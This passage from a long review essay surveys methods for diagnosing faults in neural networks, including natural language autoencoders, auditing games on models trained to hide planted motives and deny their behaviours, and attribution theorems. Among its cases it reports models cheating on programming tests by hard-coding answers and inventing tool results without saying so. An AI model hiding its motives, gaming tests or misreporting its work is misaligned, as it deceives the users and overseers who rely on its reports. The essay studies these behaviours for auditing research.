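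Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this follows from what reconstruction requires. A reading has to identify an activation, but it can do so without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine a reading in which an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

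The objection applies to the Russian case. The reconstructor might produce nearly the same activation from "the user is a native Russian speaker" as from "the reply will be in Russian", but these are different diagnoses. The first suggests a mistaken belief about the user, and the second suggests only that the model is preparing to write Russian. Counting how often the readings contain the word "Russian" can't distinguish them. The faulty training pairs can't either, because a model could learn from such pairs to pick the reply's language directly from traces in the prompt.

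Šekrst and Geld accept that investigators can check readings of ordinary behaviour by other means, as the researchers did here with training data and an attribution graph. They worry more about readings of hidden motives, because there may be no independent way to check them and they would then remain hypotheses indefinitely.

Other researchers have tried to make the readings more truthful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, score a reading by the whole range of activations compatible with it instead of by one rebuilt activation, and report that this limits the growth of invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true claims, with a language model as judge. Applying the reward throughout training made the readings vague,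 since vague claims are seldom false, but applying it only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate with little extra vagueness. However, the judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so claims about the model's inner state, which a diagnosis needs, received neither reward nor penalty.

### Editing a reading

Investigators can also test a reading by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the readings already mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers rewrote the reading to be about a mouse, put both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original). They then changed the model's activation h at that point to

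h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With α large enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited reading had no effect on Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not survive reconstruction intact.

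In the mouse experiment, the edited reading contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers edited the readings to describe a penalty for even numbers, without mentioning odd numbers. The resulting change to the activation made odd answers more common than a random change did. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief about the reward. The behaviour was fragile and seems not to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

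The same technique could help explain the language switching. If investigators changed "Russian" to "French" in the readings and the model then replied in French, that would be direct evidence that what the readings describe controls the language of the reply. A failed edit would be only weak evidence against this, because the couplet edit often failed too.

### Tests with known causes

The published cases are those where the readings proved useful, so they can't show how often readings mislead. Measuring that requires many errors with known causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) collected thousands of such errors by automated experiment. Their program looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to see which edits make the behaviour disappear.

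One error it found was in Gemma-3-27B's account of a short piece of code. The code multiplies a random fraction by a number called "max", rounds down, and adds a number called "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. This diagnosis is as clear as any based on a model's internal representations, and it didn't require access to the activations.

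Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether readings help to predict the outcome of such experiments. A language model received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. With the transcript alone, it ranked an edit that changed the behaviour above one that did not 81.4% of the time. Adding NLA readings gave 80.8%, and SAEs were no more helpful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), by contrast, reports that NLAs raised auditors' success on a model with a planted motive from under 3% to between 12% and 15%.

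The readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Of the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had a reading that explicitly stated the cause. Some readings were misleading. In one test, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not named. The readings concerned famous streamers, which suggested that Gemma had picked a well-known one. In fact, it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the program changed that setting, the behaviour disappeared.

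Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit with Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake, then tested whether a judge could tell from the readings if it had. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better versions of the NLA did not raise it. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. The account of the ignored tool result includes a claim of this type, that the model would have reported 492 if it had not already computed 491.

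Readings may be better at showing that a model has registered a falsehood. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the runs in which it invented a result without saying so. Some readings of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of readings from honest transcripts gave a false alarm, though results varied widely between trained NLAs. This makes it somewhat more credible that Opus 4.6 registered the conflict between 491 and 492, but it doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive.

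Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses. Tests of prediction don't measure how well NLAs serve that purpose, so Karvonen and colleagues tried a different comparison. They described each published case, without its cause, to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked each model ten times per case for five possible explanations. For the language switching, Opus 4.1's first guess matched the actual cause, faulty training pairs, in 9 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.5's first guess matched it in 3 of 10, and one of its first three guesses matched it in 6 of 10. For the ignored tool result, the first guess was right in all 20 attempts across the two models.

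The comparison favors guessing, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and may have included the details that mattered. Someone also has to narrow down a list of five guesses. For the language switching, the readings helped somewhat with this by showing that "Russian" came before "vodka", which nobody could have learned from the reply. For the tool result, it was easy to guess without the activations that the model relied on its own arithmetic, and the activations were more useful for testing that guess.

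## Errors planted on purpose to test the diagnosis

Faulty training pairs probably made Opus 4.6 reply in Russian, but nobody can be certain what caused an accidental error, so it is hard to measure how often a method of diagnosis is right. One solution is to plant a fault and test whether the diagnosis finds it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags in X-rays. With language models, researchers train a model to show a chosen odd behavior, then give it to investigators who do not know what to look for.

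### One motive behind dozens of habits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an auditing game with an altered version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, the team invented a scientific paper about reward models, the programs that developers often use to score a chatbot's answers during training. The paper, supposedly from Oxford, claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The team added documents about the paper to the model's training text, then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why.

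The resulting model put chocolate in recipes, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. An investigator can discover these habits by chatting with the model, but to win the game they have to find what the habits have in common. In each case, the model is doing something it has learned that reward models favour. The game therefore tests whether investigators can explain the errors as well as detect them.

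*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the planted error. People can take the test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so later studies use language models as auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave such an auditor an NLA, the tool that describes activations in English. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% of the time without one. Those without an NLA could still use other tools to examine the model's internals. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA output describing this as a known bias of reward models.

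However, the researchers' prior knowledge helped. Their NLA described activations from just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model biases. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through included individual biases but not reward models. An investigator looking for an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose.

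The part of the NLA that writes the descriptions also started as a copy of the faulty model, so its own weights contained information about the invented paper. It may have mentioned reward models because of those weights, not because the activation encoded them. Giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku would help test this. If it still mentioned reward-model biases, those mentions could not have come from the activations.

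An SAE did not help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive. In an earlier study, Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE helped only if its training text included the documents about the invented paper, which an investigator would not normally know to include.

Auditors who could search the training data did best when they had only the early training text, which contained those documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the paper almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. When auditors had all the training data, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected such a fault to originate, and did worse. An NLA did improve their success rate in that case.

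### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

Testing on a single faulty model cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour either with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary ones, or with 40,000 documents describing a fictional model that had it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, which gave four models for each behaviour.

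The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a second language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every tool. Some of the overall success rates were:

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
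| Text completion, with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In the first, text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In the second, it writes what a user would say. In the third, prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply. Scaffolding means that another language model writes many varied prompts for the tool, runs them and returns the results. Without scaffolding, the investigator often neglected the tools. In two-thirds of the runs with plain text completion, the investigator never used the tool.

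White-box tools, which read or change activations, improved on chat alone only for models trained on documents with the weaker method of discouraging admissions. On these models, five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. One of the five, steering towards honesty, scored about 11 points below chat because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. White-box tools made little difference for models trained on conversations with the weaker method. For models trained with the stronger method, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average.

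Internal evidence sometimes led the investigator to a behaviour it would otherwise have missed. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two of the scaffolded black-box tools.

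In another case, the investigator had relevant evidence but did not work out what it meant. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for this kind of cheating.

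The choice of prompts may also have limited the white-box tools. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracles all used activations from 50 general prompts. These activations would probably contain little trace of a behaviour that appears only when the user is an Anthropic researcher, and no white-box tool helped find that behaviour. When the model had to write the user's turn, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained with the weaker method.

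### Counting the false alarms

AuditBench does not penalise an investigator for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, but an engineer would have to follow up all ten. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, measured how many such wrong guesses an auditor makes. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with one flaw each. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

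The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those failures were real jumps too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. Models trained on real data have irregularities of their own, so an auditor that reports everything unusual will find the planted flaw and still be of limited use.

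A short program written for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. Like the catalogues of subtraction bugs, it worked because the people who wrote it knew which kinds of fault to include. In a side test on two unflawed neural networks, access to the weights barely improved the auditor's description of what the networks computed. These results don't show whether internal access helps to find learned faults, because Liu and Yang added the flaws to the models' outputs without changing the networks.

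### When a model explains itself

An investigator with a white-box tool may do better only because the tool prompts more questions, or because the model would have given the answer anyway. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to rule out both explanations. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each copy learned a different rule that used one to four of the facts. A simple rule might be to buy only red cars with more than 200 horsepower.

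The copies differed in how they explained their decisions. One group learned to give the true reason after each decision ("yes, because the car is red"). A second group learned only to decide, so any reason it gave when asked was unreliable. The third group learned to confidently give a reason based on facts its rule did not use.

Every investigator received the same ten cases with the model's decisions. One had nothing else, one also had the model's own explanations, and others had the output of a single white-box tool on those ten cases. A language model used this material to guess the rule, and a second applied the guess to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's decisions, in per cent:

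| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but assuming a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

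When the model explained itself truthfully, its explanation was more useful than any white-box tool. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradients and RelP (the attribution method that Arora and colleagues preferred for choosing neurons) added about 3 to 5 points, and the other internal tools added almost nothing. With only three example decisions, RelP's advantage grew to about 10 points. With rules that used four facts, all the methods scored about 57% to 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

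Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc\* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. D is the set of example decisions, V is the model's explanation, W is the tool's output, X is a new case and Y is the model's decision on it. The mutual information on the right measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the mutual information is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve accuracy.

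To see why most of the tools failed, the researchers analysed what made the scores that each tool gave to the facts vary. They knew the true rule each model followed, so they could measure how much of the variation depended on whether the rule used the fact. This accounted for about 56% of the variation for RelP but about 2% for the logit lens, where 47% depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens showed that information such as the car's colour could be decoded from the model, but gave almost no sign of whether the model relied on it to make the decision.

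The last row of the table comes from a program that had no internal access but knew that the rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the facts. It did about as well as the investigator with gradients, so knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as having gradients. But real investigators seldom know the form in advance, and the gradients were useful without that knowledge.

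### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Karvonen and colleagues use accidental errors, such as Gemma's misreading of the code with "max" and "min", rather than planted ones. They judge an explanation of an error by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. They can check such a prediction by rerunning the model, even if they don't know the true cause of the error.

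Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses that the program had selected as worth testing. The predictor, a language model, can use a tool up to five times per claim. The tool's score is how much it improves the predictor's performance over reading the conversation alone.

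Activation oracles were no more useful for this than NLAs and SAEs. With Gemma-3-27B as the target model, using the three tools under different limits changed the predictor's ability to rank true claims above false ones by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All of these differences could be due to chance. The result was similar with a second target model and with predictors from three companies. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

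This result covers only some kinds of internal evidence. The predictor could not intervene on the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The researchers also did not test gradient attribution, the only kind of internal evidence that helped in Pando. They kept only behaviours with a concrete cause in the prompt, which a reader of the conversation has a fair chance of guessing, so the test excluded causes such as faulty training data.

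In another experiment, models were trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Training improved the predictions a good deal, but Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own after training on the same data. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its behaviour.

### Traces of the planting

An obvious objection to planted faults is that the planting itself may make them easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 models that had undergone narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples that all concern one subject. They ran each model before and after the fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

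δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

The difference indicated the planted subject even though the web text was unrelated to it. For example, one model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added the difference to that model's activations and gave it an unrelated prompt, it began to write instructions for baking a cake.

An investigating language model that had these activation-difference results and could give the models five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, the best investigator did so in 39% of cases, using 50 prompts. Details were harder to identify, and the investigator gave a nearly complete account of only 30% of the models with the results, compared with 1% without them.

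Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by always making text about cakes more likely. When they replaced the part of the activations along this direction with the original model's values, three models predicted the fine-tuning text less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. Broad training, such as the training that turns a model into a chatbot, left few or no such traces, so a fault that arises during it may be much harder to diagnose this way.

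The way an error is planted also affects how easily it can be diagnosed. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average, but in only 10.8% when the researchers had worked it into the model's ordinary later training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, but changing the base model sometimes changed which methods produced the quirks that were easiest to identify.

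Minder and colleagues found that the traces faded when the training also included unrelated text, as expected if the traces result from a narrow range of examples. Szablewski and colleagues did not find a consistent effect. In their eight comparisons with activation oracles, unrelated text made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two and about the same in four. In both studies, comparing the model with its version from before the quirk made the diagnosis easier. Someone investigating an accidental fault often has no such earlier version. The engineer with the faulty X-ray classifier, for example, had no clean copy.

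Karvonen and colleagues suggest another reason why tools that succeed on planted faults fail on accidental ones. A planted fault often shows up as something that does not belong in the context. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for an active concept that nothing in the conversation mentions. In the errors that Karvonen and colleagues collected, the cause was already in the prompt. The names "max" and "min" do not stand out in Gemma's activations, because any model reading that code would represent them.

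These findings cast more doubt on the successes of white-box tools than on their failures. An NLA that sometimes finds a planted motive may do worse on a natural one, but a tool that cannot find even a planted fault is unlikely to do better on something subtler. How white-box tools compare with black-box tools is less certain, because planting can make faults easier for both to find. For example, scaffolded text completion did best on models trained on documents describing the fault, probably because continuing raw text can bring back similar material.

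### Testing for a suspected behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried one method on both planted and natural faults. They train the model on examples of a suspected behaviour while adjusting only a small, random share p of the weights that they would normally adjust. They then compare how strongly the model shows the behaviour with the result of adjusting all of them:

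R = score with share p / score with all

A model that already shows the behaviour in some contexts should need little training to show it generally, so R should be high even when p is small. The auditor must name the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen3-14B model they came from, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviours but did not exactly match them.

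The researchers also tested a natural fault in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes reports running code that it has no way to run. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which no prompt in an earlier search had elicited from the model. Safety training may explain part of the difference, because it probably makes a model slower to learn outbursts and drug advice whether or not the model has a hidden tendency towards them.

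The test on Gemma 3 27B avoids this problem. Gemma tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and the researchers compared this tendency with two harmless behaviours, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. Gemma learned to express distress with 5% of the weights but needed at least 25% to learn the other two behaviours. In a separate comparison with other models, however, the reported share needed for distress was 15% to 25%, so the threshold does not seem to be stable. An auditor could infer from a high R that the tendency probably exists, but would need to do further work to find its cause.

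## When the representations do not settle the cause

A white-box tool can miss the cause of an error because the network represents that cause only faintly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, illustrate this with a small network that receives 32 zeros and ones and gives two yes-or-no answers:

easy answer = A

hard answer = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy answer equals input A. The hard answer is 1 when an odd number of the inputs W, X, Y and Z are 1. The other 27 inputs are noise.

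After training, the network got both answers right on new inputs. Both outputs depend on the same last hidden layer, yet the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance there and the hard answer only about 5%. Variance measures how widely the activations spread around their average, and a feature explains the share of it that one could predict from the feature's value.

Many common analyses are based on the assumption that a signal with more variance matters more. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which activations vary most, and investigators often look only at the first few. When the researchers plotted the first two components for this network, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and the hard answer had no visible effect. In the original experiments, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations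 are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, also removed all but the top components and computed the network's answers from what remained. With two components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but its hard answers were no better than chance until they kept at least four.

Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in both. By this measure, a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Networks trained only on the hard task did not even look much like each other. If the two-task network developed a fault in its answers to the hard task, comparing it with a healthy copy this way might show almost no difference.

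The imbalance has two main causes. The first is that networks learn easy features first, and the imbalance shrank when the hard task was trained first. The second is that a hard feature can be represented in more ways, so its variance is spread over more directions. To allow for this, the researchers gave each of the 16 possible patterns of W, X, Y and Z its own label and measured how much variance the labels explained together. The imbalance disappeared when they used this measure and trained the hard task first.

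They could make those labels only because they already knew which four inputs mattered. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that some important features may be hard to detect without knowing beforehand what the system represents. SAEs may have the same weakness, since their training most rewards reconstructing high-variance features, though the researchers did not test this.

Someone diagnosing an error has the advantage of knowing that a particular output is wrong. In this network, they can use the output weights for the hard answer to find the direction that matters, however little variance it has. They would still have to work out that the direction represents whether four particular inputs contain an odd number of ones. In a large model with many kinds of output, it is also much harder to list all the behaviours that need explaining.

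### Computing with encrypted numbers

A system can compute with features that an outside reader cannot decode. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

A simple version works for exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Take the bits 1 and 0 and the secret keys 1 and 0. To encrypt the bits, XOR each one with its key, which gives 0 and 0. A computer that receives only the encrypted bits XORs them and gets 0. Someone with the keys XORs the two keys, which gives 1, and then XORs that with the computer's result to recover the right answer, 1. If the keys are random, each encrypted bit is 0 half the time whatever the original was, so a probe trained on the encrypted bits could only guess. Full homomorphic schemes can carry out any algebraic calculation on encrypted data.

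The example shows that a failed probe does not prove that a feature is absent. It gives little reason to expect trained networks to hide features this way, because calculating this way is too slow for many practical purposes. A network with ordinary inputs and outputs would also have to encrypt and decrypt internally, so its weights would contain the key. An investigator could in principle find the key, but would first have to suspect that it existed.

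### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried methods from brain research on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, and could see the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment.

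They first removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, but those transistors perform simple, general operations, such as part of an addition, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Other methods were also misleading. The activity of five transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of them directly helped set it. The researchers also reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information.

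The chip is a harsh test in one respect. A game's instructions are stored in memory outside the processor, so no transistor could be specific to one game, whereas a neural network's weights contain what it has learned. Jonas and Kording also think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They write that the right structure for the brain would be reasonably easy to test if researchers had a way of hypothesising it, but the complete recordings of the chip did not supply such a hypothesis.

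### The same answers from different hidden units

A correct hypothesis about one network may be wrong about another that behaves identically. Consider two networks that compute the XOR of inputs x and y. Network 1 has one hidden unit for OR (at least one input is 1) and one for AND (both inputs are 1), and it subtracts the second from the first. Network 2 has one hidden unit that is 1 when only x is 1 and another that is 1 when only y is 1, and it adds them.

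| x | y | Network 1: OR, AND | Network 2: only x, only y | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network 1 has the same hidden activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while Network 2 has the same hidden activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each network discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no formula can convert the hidden activations of one into those of the other.

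Now suppose both networks wrongly answer 1 when both inputs are 1. The AND unit in Network 1 may be stuck at 0, while the "only x" unit in Network 2 may have stopped checking y. These faults need different repairs, and looking at the hidden units would show which fault is present.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, constructed a more formal case with two noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without. At the moment of measurement, both had the same output probabilities for every input, so no number of such input–output trials could distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording four units did so after about four trials.

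### Many explanations of one network

Those recordings settled the matter because the researchers had only two candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took a single network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each, and searched for every explanation that would pass the field's tests.

In their first search, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and then tried to label each unit in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, which had about 536 valid labellings each on average.

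In their second search, the researchers started with an algorithm, such as a particular combination of OR and AND gates, and looked for units that corresponded to its steps. They tested the units by giving them the activations they would have had on another input and checking whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

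As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for realistic models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has few cases to account for, and many of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

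*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports findings in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that suggest explanations are not unique there either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. The different circuits might just be variants of one mechanism, as *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) says earlier work found, but the circuits found in that paper itself were not functionally interchangeable.

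Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. For diagnosis, uniqueness matters when two explanations imply different repairs or predict different answers to new inputs. An investigator can then test one against the other, as the teachers did with BUGGY. If two explanations agree on every repair and every prediction, an engineer can use either.

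### A theorem about attribution

Attributions can also have this problem, even though they do not describe a mechanism. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large class of attribution methods can be no better than guessing at showing whether a model relies on a feature.

Suppose an engineer wants to know how a model f responds to feature j of an input x, such as the brightness of a tag. The engineer has two possible descriptions, g₀ and g₁, of how the output behaves as x_j moves by up to δ in either direction. The output might stay flat under g₀ and rise under g₁.

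The theorem covers any attribution method Φ that is complete and linear. Both properties involve a baseline μ, a set of inputs for comparison, such as the training data or a black image.

Complete: Σ_j Φ_j(f, μ, x) = f(x) − E_{X∼μ}[f(X)]

Linear: if f(x) = Σ_j f_j(x_j), then Φ_j(f, μ, x) = Φ(f_j, μ_j, x_j)

The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. If the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's effect. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

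The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take every value in some interval that extends beyond x_j ± δ on both sides, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling in the part of that interval outside x_j ± δ.
2. For both g₀ and g₁, the possible models include every model that follows the description while x_j is within δ of its present value, whatever the other features are, and that consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

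Let the specificity of a test be the lowest probability, over all models that follow g₀, that the test correctly accepts g₀. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models that follow g₁, that it correctly rejects g₀. The theorem states that for any test based only on the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

When the representations do not settle the cause, a test's guaranteed probability of clearing a clean model and its guaranteed probability of catching a faulty one add up to at most 1. If a test is guaranteed to clear a clean model with probability 0.9, it cannot be guaranteed to catch a faulty one with probability above 0.1. A coin toss reaches the limit, with a probability of 0.5 for each.

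With a single feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to f(x) minus the baseline average. If f(x) is 0 and the baseline average is −1, the attribution is 1 whether the model is flat near x or rises steeply there. Both are possible because the model's values further from x can always be adjusted to keep the average at −1.

This is a worst-case result, and training might produce only models whose attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, whereas a copyright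 tag covers many, so they do not directly test the horse heatmaps. The theorem extends to groups of features, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves a positive result for a different kind of attribution that scores groups.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. Suppose the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the engineer wants to detect a change of at least ε. With n randomly chosen values, the test raises no false alarms, and its sensitivity is

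1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 runs give a sensitivity of 90%. For a watermark of ten pixels, the researchers estimate that reaching the same sensitivity would take about 20,000 runs. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the engineer has to name the feature first.

### Whether interventions break the tie

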